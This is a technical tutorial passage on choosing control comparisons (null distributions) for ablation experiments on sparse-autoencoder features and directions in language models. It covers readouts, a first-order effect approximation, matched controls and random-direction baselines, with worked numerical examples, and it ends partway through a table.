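# Choosing null distributions for feature ablation experiments in language models

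## What an ablation experiment measures and why it needs a comparison

An ablation experiment removes one part of a neural network's internal computation, runs the network without it, and records how the output changes. Researchers who find a unit in a language model that becomes active on Arabic text, for example, can use ablation to test whether the model's predictions depend on that unit or whether its activity only correlates with the text.

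The experiment measures a change in performance, such as a loss of 4 percentage points of accuracy on a test. That number is hard to interpret on its own, because removing some other part of the model might also have lowered accuracy. So the researcher has to remove other parts for comparison, and what the result can mean depends largely on which parts they choose.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. In their influential paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary item. Each layer applies a linear projection to the residual stream, computes an output from the result,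 and adds that output back in. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an experimenter can subtract something at a chosen layer and run the remaining layers on the edited vector. The vector's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product h·v gives the amount of v in the residual stream vector h.

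One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts some variable from h, and use its weights as the direction. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on an inner layer of a one-layer model; the same recipe works on the residual stream, where it gives

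h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector. Each feature i has a fixed decoder direction dᵢ and an activation aᵢ that varies from token to token. To compute aᵢ, the encoder subtracts b from h, takes the dot product with the feature's encoder weights, adds an offset, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training pushes the sum close to h while penalising large total activation, so most activations are exactly zero. A feature fires at a token when its activation there is above zero. The dictionary is the full set of features, usually several times as many as h has dimensions.

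Very few of a dictionary's features fire at once. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses public dictionaries of 16,384 features, chosen so that 10 to 20 features, or about one in a thousand, are active per token. A bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily have more active features. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), one sparsity setting gives an average of 19 active features at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, whether the dictionary has 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 features.

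Bricken and colleagues also give an early example of an ablation, using a feature that fired mostly on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens at which the feature fired. When they set the feature's activation to zero throughout a short Arabic passage, the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse, and its prediction of a full stop got better.

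### Two ways of removing something

The simplest operation is projection. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces h with

h − (h·v)v

and the result has no component along v at all. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applies this to directions that probes have found. Feature ablation instead removes what the autoencoder attributes to one feature, replacing h with

h − a·d

where a is the feature's activation at that token and d its decoder direction. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, uses this form.

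Projection and feature ablation can differ even when v and d are the same vector. For example, in a two-dimensional stream with h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and a feature activation of 2, projection leaves (0, 4) but feature ablation leaves (1, 4). Feature ablation subtracts only 2 of the 3 units along d, and other features may account for the rest. At a token where h = (3, 1) and the feature's activation is 0, projection still removes 3 units, while feature ablation leaves h unchanged.

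Projection edits every token except the rare one where h·v is zero, while feature ablation edits only the tokens where the feature fires. With 20 features active per token, at most 1,000 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary can fire on a 50-token prompt, and ablating any of the others leaves the model's output unchanged.

The formula for feature ablation subtracts from h itself, and not from the autoencoder's approximation of h. That detail saves the experiment from a large artefact. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 16,384 features and 19 active, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports that swapping h for its approximation raises the model's prediction loss by 0.45 before anyone has ablated anything. Some studies substitute a mean value for the activation instead of removing the contribution, which Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*,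 write as adding (r − a)·d for a fixed reference value r. (If r is above zero, this edits silent tokens too.)

Neither operation necessarily deletes a concept from the model. Jiang projected out a probe's direction in the first layer of a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, then trained a fresh probe on the edited vectors. The fresh probe predicted the depth with accuracy 1.000, the same as before the edit, because the information was also present along other directions. An ablation measures how much the output depends on the particular thing removed, which may be more or less than it depends on the concept.

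### Readouts

The readout is the quantity that the researcher compares before and after the ablation. Three are common.

Task accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. If the model answers 164 of 200 correctly when intact and 156 after the ablation, accuracy falls 4 points, from 82% to 78%. Jiang divides this drop by the difference between intact accuracy and chance. On a two-choice test, where chance is 50%, that difference is 32 points, so the relative drop is 4/32, or 0.125.

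The logit of a target token is the score the model gives it before turning scores into probabilities. If an ablation lowers the logit of "Paris" from 14.2 to 13.7, the effect is −0.5, and the odds of "Paris" fall to about 61% of what they were if every other logit is unchanged. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to a single vocabulary item. They ablated each feature where it fires and averaged the change in that item's logit over those positions. The mean change was −0.522 for numbers and digits but only −0.063 for content nouns, so an effect of half a logit is large for this kind of feature.

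KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token probability distribution before the ablation, p, with the distribution after it, p′. It is the sum over the vocabulary of p·ln(p/p′). For a three-token vocabulary, a shift from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives a KL divergence of about 0.085.

These readouts can give different results for the same ablation. If the correct answer leads the next most likely one by 3 logits, an ablation that reduces the lead by half a logit changes the KL divergence but not the accuracy. KL divergence also doesn't show whether an ablation helped or hurt the correct answer, because it is never negative. When Guo and colleagues ablated one feature in Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the probability of "Turkish" rose from 0.349 to 0.403. The KL divergence would be positive there, just as it would if the ablation had made "Turkish"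 less likely.

### Why zero is the wrong comparison

Testing whether an ablation's effect differs from zero is nearly uninformative when the effect is measured with KL divergence, because KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Any feature whose removal changes the output distribution at all will pass.

The change in accuracy or logits can at least be zero, but arbitrary deletions often worsen these measures too. Jiang deleted sets of random directions from small sequence models with 128-dimensional residual streams. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions reduced relative accuracy by between 0.31 and 0.64, depending on the architecture. In Pythia-160M, a larger pretrained model with 768 dimensions, deleting 256 random directions reduced it by 0.418. This may be because the residual stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that a model has far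 more neurons writing to the stream than the stream has dimensions, so a randomly chosen direction is likely to carry information that later components use.

However, the damage from removing something arbitrary varies with the task, the model and the amount removed, so each experiment has to measure it. On a parity task (is the number of ones so far odd or even?), deleting 66 to 100 random directions from the same kinds of small model caused at most 0.024 damage on average. Deleting a single random direction, chosen to carry about as much variance as the probe's direction, never caused more than 0.004.

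That measurement is the null distribution, which is the spread of effects from ablating many controls that lack the property claimed for the candidate. The candidate is the feature or direction under test, and a control is something else that the researcher ablates in the same way. In the earlier example, ablating the candidate lowered accuracy by 4 points. Suppose the researcher also ablates 100 controls. If 99 of them lower accuracy by less than 1 point and the other lowers it by 1.5, the candidate's effect is unusually large. If the controls lower accuracy by 3.8 points on average and 40 of them lower it by 4 or more, the same 4-point drop is ordinary. A p-value is calculated from the share of controls whose effects match or exceed the candidate's.

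Running more test questions is not a substitute for comparing against controls. With enough questions, a researcher can show that the 4-point drop is not due to the particular questions chosen, but in the second case above the drop would still be unremarkable. Sampling error over questions is separate from the spread over controls, and it is easy to mistake a small error bar on the first for evidence about the second.

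*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 features, each associated with a concept, by subtracting the feature's contribution and measuring whether predictions worsened more on that concept than elsewhere. About 45% of the features passed. Taken alone, that figure could reflect the features or a lenient test, since ablating any active feature can change predictions for reasons unrelated to the concept. The 45% is informative because controls with similar firing rates and activation sizes, tested on the same concepts, passed only 0.5% of the time.

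Under this definition, controls must lack the property claimed for the candidate feature. Bricken and colleagues found several features in a single dictionary that respond to Arabic script. A researcher who tested one of them against controls that included the others would be comparing it with near-copies and would underestimate its effect.

The size of a feature's activation can also distort the comparison. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that across 303 single-feature ablations in Pythia-410M, activation alone has a rank correlation of 0.896 with the resulting KL divergence. Ablating a candidate feature can therefore have a larger effect than ablating the controls simply because the candidate is more active, so researchers have moved beyond choosing controls without regard to activation.

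The main families of control are these:

- Random directions are vectors drawn without regard to what the model represents, singly or in sets that span a random subspace; Jiang compares each probe direction with 500 of them.
- Random features come from the candidate's own dictionary, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), or from a dictionary that nobody has trained.
- Frequency-matched controls fire at about the same share of tokens as the candidate.
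- Controls matched on edit size remove a vector of about the same length, which Cho and colleagues approximate by requiring a control's mean activation to lie within a factor of two of the candidate's.
- Controls matched on general importance harm the model about as much as the candidate does on ordinary text, so that extra harm on the task points to something specific to the task.

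## What makes an ablation effect large, and which null answers which claim

Each of these controls matches the candidate in some respects and differs in others. To a first approximation, three respects determine the size of an ablation's effect: how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires, and how much worse the model does per unit of the feature removed. A candidate can exceed a control on any of the three, but a researcher who writes "this feature matters for the task" usually means only one or two of them.

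### The first-order approximation

Ablating a feature at token t replaces h with h − aₜd, where aₜ is the feature's activation there. If the edit is small, the readout changes by roughly the size of the edit times the slope of the readout in that direction. Call the slope gₜ. It is the rate at which the readout rises as one adds d to the residual stream at token t, including any consequences for later tokens. One backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training, gives the slope at every token of a prompt. The average effect of the ablation is then

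effect ≈ −E[aₜgₜ]

where E means the average over tokens. Guo and colleagues call the right-hand side the intervention attribution. They split it in two, using the fact that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance:

−E[aₜgₜ] = −E[aₜ]·E[gₜ] − cov(aₜ, gₜ)

They do this separately at each position in the prompt and add up the results, but the algebra is the same. The mean term is what the effect would be if the feature's activation were uncorrelated with the slope. The covariance term corrects for features firing at particular tokens, where the slope may be quite different from its average.

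For a feature that fires rarely, the covariance term can be larger than the mean term. Suppose a feature fires at 1 token in 100, always with activation 10, and the readout is the model's prediction loss. Suppose also that removing one unit along d adds 0.03 to the loss at tokens where the feature fires, and would add only 0.001 elsewhere. The first-order effect is 0.01 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.003. The mean term is the mean activation, 0.1, times the average loss increase over all tokens, about 0.0013 per unit, which gives only 0.00013. The covariance accounts for the other 96% of the effect. If the same feature fired at half of all tokens, the average loss increase would be 0.0155 per unit and the covariance would be slightly smaller than the mean term.

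Guo and colleagues give the general rule for an edit at one position. Ignoring signs, the ratio of the covariance term to the mean term is the correlation between activation and slope, multiplied by the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of each. A feature that fires at half the tokens, always with the same activation, has a coefficient of variation of 1. If it fires at 1 token in 100, its coefficient of variation is about 10.

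Guo and colleagues found this when they tested ablation on four real models. The covariance term was larger than the mean term for 52% of the estimates in GPT-2, 34% in Gemma-2-2B, 39% in Gemma-2-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. In 26% of the GPT-2 estimates, it reversed the sign of the mean term. These shares are rough because many of the covariances are too noisy to distinguish from zero. But when they drew features from those that fire at the final position on at least 10% of prompts, the covariance term was larger in only 3 to 4% of cases on the Gemma models. That fits the rarity explanation, although the two selections also differed in other ways.

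It is simpler to average only over the tokens where the feature fires. That gives

effect ≈ p × a × s

where p is the share of task tokens at which the feature fires, a is its mean activation when it fires, and s is its sensitivity, the loss added per unit removed. If s is an average over the firing tokens, with each token weighted by its activation, this is the same first-order approximation as before, with the covariance folded into s. It also means that a researcher has to measure s where the feature fires. A slope averaged over all tokens would recover only the mean term.

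Sensitivity varies widely between features. On the prompt about Turkey from the previous section, Guo and colleagues compared two features of Gemma-2-9B. Ablating one removed a vector of norm 97 and changed the standardised log-probability of "Turkish" by 0.015. Ablating the other removed a vector of norm 24 and changed it by 0.201. Per unit of norm, the second effect was more than fifty times as large.

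### Where the approximation breaks down

The slope describes the readout at the unedited residual stream, and it can change between there and the edited one. Suppose the readout is x²/4 and the ablation takes x from 2 to 0. The slope at x = 2 is 1, so the first-order prediction is a fall of 2, but the readout only falls by 1.

The missing part is mostly the second-order term, which is half the curvature times the square of the edit (exactly 1 in the toy case). In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this term for interventions that replace a component's activation with its value on another prompt. They divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate and distrust the estimate when the ratio approaches 1. The curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, so it can't be estimated from the component alone. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times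 the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Computing the correction takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass.

Attention commonly causes errors in gradient estimates. A transformer turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1, and a weight close to 0 or 1 barely changes when its score changes slightly. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates can therefore miss real effects. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the slope misses the growth of a small weight w, which becomes large only once its score has risen by about ln(1/w), or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

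For single-feature ablations, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the sign of the real effect in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect. Its accuracy on size varied by model. Within tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but a little under 0.6 on the two Gemma models. When they pushed the residual stream along a feature's direction by the feature's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of features. At five times the maximum, that rose to 65 to 74%. Ablating one feature never removes more than its maximum activation at any token, so it usually stays in the range where the gradient approximation is useful.

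Gradient estimates have been less accurate for other interventions. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early test, found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of swapping activations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one model that controls a robot from images and instructions.

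Another problem is that the effects of ablating several features at once don't have to add up. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), removing four backup attention heads has more than twice the effect of removing two. Guo and colleagues ablated ten features on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language. The predicted effects summed to +0.316, but the actual change was −0.066.

The size of an ablation effect also depends on the readout. Accuracy has no useful slope, because a small edit either flips an answer or leaves it alone, so p × a × s suits loss and logits better. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) proves that KL divergence has zero slope at the unedited model, because it is at its minimum there. The leading term of the divergence depends on the square of the edit, so removing three times as much increases it about nine times. This makes a control that removes too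 little an even worse comparison under KL divergence than under loss. Across the 303 single-feature ablations in Pythia-410M mentioned earlier, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports a rank correlation of 0.997 between the quadratic prediction and the measured KL divergence, well above the figure for activation alone.

None of this makes the formula a substitute for running the ablation. It is useful here because it shows what a comparison holds fixed.

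### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. The model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and its vectors have a typical length of 150. The candidate fires on 40% of the task's tokens with a mean activation of 12, and removing each unit of activation adds 0.02 to the loss. Ablating the candidate therefore adds 0.4 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.096 to the average loss per token. The table compares this effect with those of five controls.

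| What the researcher ablates | p | a | s | Effect | Candidate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.4 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.096 | |
| Random direction | 1 | 3.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | about 60-fold |
| Random feature | 0.005 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 480-fold |
| Feature matched on frequency | 0.4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 6-fold |
| Feature matched on frequency and edit size | 0.4 | 12 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 2-fold |
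| Feature matched on frequency, edit size and sensitivity | 0.4 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.096 | none |

For the random direction, a is the typical size of the component that projection removes. Dividing the vector's squared length, 22,500, among 2,304 perpendicular directions gives about 9.8 each, and the square root of that is about 3.1. The component can be positive or negative, so removing it helps at some tokens and hurts at others, and s is what remains after these effects partly cancel.

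The candidate's effect is 480 times that of a random feature because it fires 80 times as often on this task and three times as strongly, and ablating it does twice as much damage per unit of activation (80 × 3 × 2). Reporting only the 480 would probably lead readers to think that the model depends on the candidate's content to an extraordinary degree, when a factor of 240 comes from how often and how strongly it fires.

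The candidate's 60-fold advantage over a random direction comes from different factors. The random direction edits every token, so its frequency is higher than the candidate's. Most of the candidate's advantage comes from its s, which is 40 times as large, and the same would be true of many other features. The control matched on frequency and edit size is an ordinary feature apart from being common and strong, and its effect is still 30 times that of the random direction.

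A p-value alone would not show most of these differences. If the controls' effects vary little around the values in the table, the candidate's effect exceeds every control's in each of the first four comparisons, and all four give the smallest p-value that the number of controls allows. The size of the advantage therefore needs to be reported alongside the p-value.

In real features, the three factors are related. Noël found that the median edit size in one dictionary was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Matching features on frequency would therefore also partly match them on edit size.

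*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) found a similar shrinkage with real brain recordings. The study filtered the alpha rhythm out of EEG recordings, fed them to a network trained on such data, and compared the result with a sham filter. The alpha filter changed the firing of the network's sparse-autoencoder features 7.33 times as much as the sham did, but 1.42 times as much once the two filters distorted the signal by equal amounts. The paper warns against treating the difference between these ratios as the part of the effect that distortion caused. The ratio also depends heavily on how size is defined. Dividing the original responses by the spectral energy removed, instead of matching on distortion, gave a ratio of 0.28, which would make the sham filter the more disruptive one.

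### From claim to null

The null has to match the claim the researcher wants to make. The table lists six claims, each with the null that tests it and the explanations that remain if the candidate passes.

| Claim: "Ablating this feature does more harm…" | Null | What a pass leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| "…than an arbitrary perturbation" | Random directions, edited by the same amount at the same tokens | Most features the model uses might pass |
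| "…than other features of this dictionary" | Random features from the same dictionary | The candidate may be more common, stronger or more important in general |
| "…than equally common features" | Features that fire at about the same share of tokens | The candidate may fire more strongly, or at tokens where any edit does more harm |
| "…than equally large edits" | Features whose ablation removes a vector of about the same length | The candidate may be important for all text, including the task's |
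| "…on this task than its general importance predicts" | Features that do about as much harm on ordinary text | The harm may come from something the task shares with other tasks, and the candidate may be a lucky find |
| "…than my search would find by chance" | The whole search, repeated on data without the claimed relationship | Everything that the comparison inside the search leaves unexplained |

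*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, explains that an arbitrary perturbation measures how much of an effect would follow from any perturbation of the same size at the same place. Beating this null is a low bar, as an experiment in Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows. Eftekharizadeh put a sentence naming a wrong answer before multiple-choice questions, then fitted a direction that predicted which answer the sentence had named. In all three runs on one model, intervening on this direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, even though it carried no information about the named answer. Presumably the fitting procedure tends to find directions that the model is sensitive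 to, whatever the labels are.

If the controls are other features from the same dictionary, a larger effect for the candidate can't be explained merely by its being a learned feature, because the controls were learned too. However, some features in a dictionary matter for reasons unrelated to any concept. In some models, a few enormous activations account for nearly all the variance, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features that reconstruct these activations dominate rankings of ablation damage. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second dictionary from a separate training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A candidate could therefore have a larger effect than nearly every other feature because it helps reconstruct the enormous activations.

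Ablating attention heads can also have a larger effect than controls without strong evidence that the effect is specific to one task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), ablating five GPT-2 heads affected a copying task more than ablating random heads or heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for each comparison), but the evidence that the effect was specific to copying was not robust.

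Matched features are a harder test, and some candidates pass it. Cho and colleagues found that ablating their single-token features still did more damage than ablating controls with similar activation at the same positions. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matched controls on both frequency and mean activation, and the model corrected itself less often only when the candidate features were ablated. Neither kind of matching controls for sensitivity, though, so a feature that matters for all text could pass both tests.

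The claim about general importance is closest to what people usually mean when they call a feature "the Arabic feature" or "the arithmetic feature". It compares harm in one place with harm elsewhere, and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows why this comparison is needed in addition to simpler tests. To pass that paper's first test, which came before any ablation, a feature's activations had to be concentrated on one next token, at more than four times that token's base rate. All 16 null features, which included random directions and nearly dead features, failed this test, but fewer than half of the real features that passed it also passed the ablation test described earlier.

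The last claim in the table is about luck in selecting a feature. Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 features with no special role in the task and keeps the one with the largest effect. About 10 of them will exceed the 99th percentile of the null distribution, so the selected feature's effect will look large against any of the first five nulls. Testing it on fresh prompts helps only partly, because a feature that is unusual for some irrelevant reason will still be unusual on new prompts. The null has to include the search, as Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels do for a fitted direction, because the scrambled direction went through the same fitting as the real one.

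*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations with one another but have no link to the task label beyond those correlations. The method drops features whose link to the label is no stronger than that of their copies, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the rest to a chosen level, such as 10%. This controls errors about which activations are associated with the label but, as Guo and colleagues point out, does not test the effect of an intervention.

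### Is a tighter match always better?

The constructed example strongly supports tight matching. Each property the researcher matched removed an explanation unrelated to the feature's content, and the apparent advantage fell from 480-fold to 2-fold. Someone who stopped at random features would have been badly misled. On this view, the best control is as similar to the candidate as possible, and if ablating the candidate has no larger effect than ablating that control, little of the candidate's effect came from its content.

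A feature's effect works through some mechanism, and if the researcher matches on that mechanism, the effect disappears from the comparison even though it is real. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* discusses studies that estimate how much obesity raises the risk of death while controlling for diabetes and heart disease. Obesity causes those conditions and they kill people, so controlling for them hides part of the danger. A review it cites classified 34 of 97 studies as possibly over-adjusted in this way. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the whole effect runs through one intermediate variable and adjusting for that variable gives an estimate of exactly zero. Restricting or matching on it has the same result.

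Suppose the candidate feature from the constructed example responds to digits and the task is arithmetic. It fires on 40% of the tokens because arithmetic prompts contain many digits. Whether to match the null on this frequency depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model relies on this feature for arithmetic, firing on digits is part of the mechanism, and matching on frequency within the task removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to find. If the claim is that the feature matters more than other features that fire equally often during arithmetic, matching is right.

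A middle course is to match controls on how often they fire in ordinary text. Suppose the digit feature fires at 2% of ordinary tokens, and typical controls with the same frequency also fire at 2% of arithmetic tokens. Their effect is 0.02 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.0008, so the candidate's advantage is 120-fold instead of 6-fold. This still rules out the explanation that the candidate is common everywhere, but keeps its concentration on arithmetic in the comparison. It also avoids choosing controls that have the property they should lack, since features that fire at 40% of arithmetic tokens may well include some for operators, equals signs or other kinds of digit.

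Overmatching can also make an effect look larger. Smit and colleagues simulated a case in which women with more education had a 2-percentage-point higher risk of breast cancer. Education also lowered the risk by reducing smoking, so adjusting for smoking removed that path and raised the estimate to 13 points. For an ablation example, suppose the candidate fires at only 5% of task tokens, with a = 12 and s = 0.02 as before, so that its effect is 0.012. A control that fires at 40% of them, with a = 4 and s = 0.01, has a larger effect of 0.016. If the control is matched on frequency, its effect falls to 0.002, and the candidate's is 6 times as large. Both comparisons are correct, but only the unmatched one shows which feature the task depends on more.

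Tight matching also reduces statistical precision, even when it is on the right property. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, explains how matching on variables closely tied to the exposure can leave nearly every matched group with no variation in exposure to learn from. Dictionaries can similarly run out of suitable controls. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) paired features from one group with features of similar frequency rank from other groups. Allowing a difference of up to 20 percentile points kept 86.2% of the pairs, and allowing only 5 points kept 55.2%. The stricter match made the frequencies much more alike but widened the confidence interval for the difference between the groups by more than 40%. The estimate changed little, from −2.00 to −2.45 percentage points, so in that case the looser match would have led to the same conclusion.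 A tight tolerance can also exclude the most interesting candidates, since a feature that is extreme in both frequency and size may have no close match in the dictionary.

So tighter matching is better only for properties that offer a rival explanation to the claim. For each property, the researcher can ask whether the claim would still hold if the whole effect were due to that property. If an engineer wants to know which features a compressed model must keep, it doesn't matter whether a feature is important because it fires often, and matching on frequency would be a mistake. If the claim is about what the feature represents, it would fail if the effect were due entirely to edit size, so matching on edit size is necessary. Eftekharizadeh gives a similar rule, which is to match the nuisance properties as closely as possible, remove the identity of the variable under test, and report whatever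 remains unmatched. Where it is unclear whether a property offers a rival explanation, reporting the comparison with and without the match lets readers decide.

Matching on sensitivity needs the most care. In the last row of the constructed example, the controls match the candidate on p, a and s, all measured on the task. The effect is the product of the three, so the candidate's advantage must vanish whatever the feature does, and the result is uninformative. Matching on sensitivity measured on ordinary text is informative because the advantage can either survive or vanish. Suppose the candidate adds 0.01 per unit on ordinary text and 0.02 on the task. If controls with the same frequency, edit size and ordinary-text sensitivity add only 0.01 per unit on the task, the candidate keeps a 2-fold advantage. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that solve physics equations. It matches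 controls on the total change in the network's output, then tests whether the candidate's effect falls more heavily on the region where its concept applies.

Even matching controls on general importance can hide a feature's role if the task occurs in most text. Nearly all English text requires verbs to agree with their subjects, so ablating a feature that handles agreement will hurt performance on ordinary text for that reason. Controls matched on that harm would hide the feature's role in agreement, unless the researcher measured general importance on text where agreement doesn't come up.

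## Random directions and random subspaces

The least demanding claim in the previous section was that ablating the candidate does more harm than an arbitrary perturbation. The null for that claim is a set of random directions, which are the easiest controls to make because they need neither an autoencoder nor labelled data. There are several ways to draw them, and ablating a candidate can do much more harm than ablating one kind of random direction but less than ablating another.

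### Drawing an isotropic direction

The simplest method is to draw an isotropic random direction, meaning that every direction is equally likely. The researcher draws one number from a standard normal distribution for each of the residual stream's d dimensions, which gives a vector g, and divides g by its length. This works because the probability density of g depends only on its length, not its direction. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between 0 and 1, the default of many random-number functions, does not work because every coordinate is then positive. In a high-dimensional space, any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the controls would all point in roughly the same direction.

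An isotropic random direction v is a weak null because it barely overlaps with any fixed direction u, such as a feature's decoder direction. If u is one of d orthogonal axes, the squared components of v along those axes sum to 1. By symmetry they all have the same average, so the expected squared overlap (u·v)² is 1/d. For d = 2,304, this is about 0.0004, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.02.

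The same reasoning gives the amount of variance removed. Let Σ be the activation covariance, the matrix that holds the variance of each coordinate of the residual stream and the covariance of each pair. The total variance is its trace, tr(Σ), and the variance along v is vᵀΣv. Averaged over isotropic draws, this is tr(Σ)/d. Projecting out an isotropic direction therefore removes 1/d of the variance on average, whatever shape the activations have. (Projection also removes the mean activation's component along v, which the variance leaves out. The average of (h·v)² counts both.)

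### What beating an isotropic null shows

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared concept directions with isotropic random directions in 29 language models, for 17 concepts such as sarcasm and negation. Each concept direction was the difference between the mean activations of sentences that express the concept and matched sentences that don't. Henry measured separation, the distance between the two groups' means divided by the spread within the groups. Ablating the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3% on average, while ablating a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio of the two reductions was 2,552 over 472 combinations of model and concept.

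Henry does not treat that ratio as an effect size, because the random baseline depends on the model's dimensionality. If a random direction removes about 1/d of the separation, dividing by it multiplies the concept's effect by d. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an effect of 0.663 becomes a ratio of about 2,700, which adds no information about the concept. Across the models, the ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to width, so a model twice as wide would have about twice the ratio even if its concept directions mattered no more.

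Henry relies instead on a simpler count, in which the concept direction beat all ten of its random controls in all 472 combinations. This rules out the possibility that removing any direction would destroy the separation, but little else, because Henry had already excluded 21 combinations in which ablating the concept direction failed to reduce separation, and removing a direction that joins two group means almost inevitably affects the distance between them. The experiment also didn't measure the models' behaviour.

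In a smaller study, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) scored 636 sentences from −5 (despairing) to 5 (serene) and, for each of five models, fitted a direction that predicts the score from the model's vectors. The fitted directions accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance. Random directions, 500 per model, accounted for between 0.049% and 0.259% on average. These two averages are about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, for the widest model (2,048) and the narrowest (384). In the widest model, the fitted direction accounted for almost 100 times as much variance as a typical random one, so comparing the effects of ablating them also compares edits of very different sizes.

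### Matching the number of dimensions

Many candidate features are subspaces, because a property with dozens of values can rarely be represented along a single direction. The usual control is a random subspace of the same dimension, k. To ablate one, the researcher generates k Gaussian vectors, converts them into k perpendicular unit vectors (e.g. by QR decomposition), and subtracts the component of h along each. On average, this removes k/d of the variance.

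In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this control to study BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. Probes could recover parts of speech from BERT's vectors, but that didn't show that BERT used this information to predict words, so the researchers erased it and measured how much worse the predictions became. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict part of speech, projects out the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier on what remains until the classifiers do barely better than always guessing the most common label.

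"Amnesic Probing" added two controls. The first, Rand, removes as many random directions as INLP did. The second, Selectivity, gives the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrains the layers after the edit. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

Both controls were informative for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. INLP removed 264 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while Rand cut it only to 89.65%. Returning the labels raised accuracy to 97.26%. The results were much less clear for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and accuracy fell to 7.05%. But Rand alone lowered it to 12.31%, so INLP could lower it little further. Returning the labels restored accuracy only to 73.78%, so INLP had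 probably removed other information as well.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with INLP and two milder methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, computed from the difference between that label's mean vector and the mean of the rest. LEACE also removes about one direction per label, and provably erases all linear information about the property. The table shows the results for dependency labels when BERT can't see the word it has to predict. BERT's accuracy in this setting is 56.98% before any edit. Similarity is the average cosine between a vector before and after the edit.

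| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal | Similarity after erasure | Similarity after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 738 | 16.96% | 9.24% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 44.61% | 56.70% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
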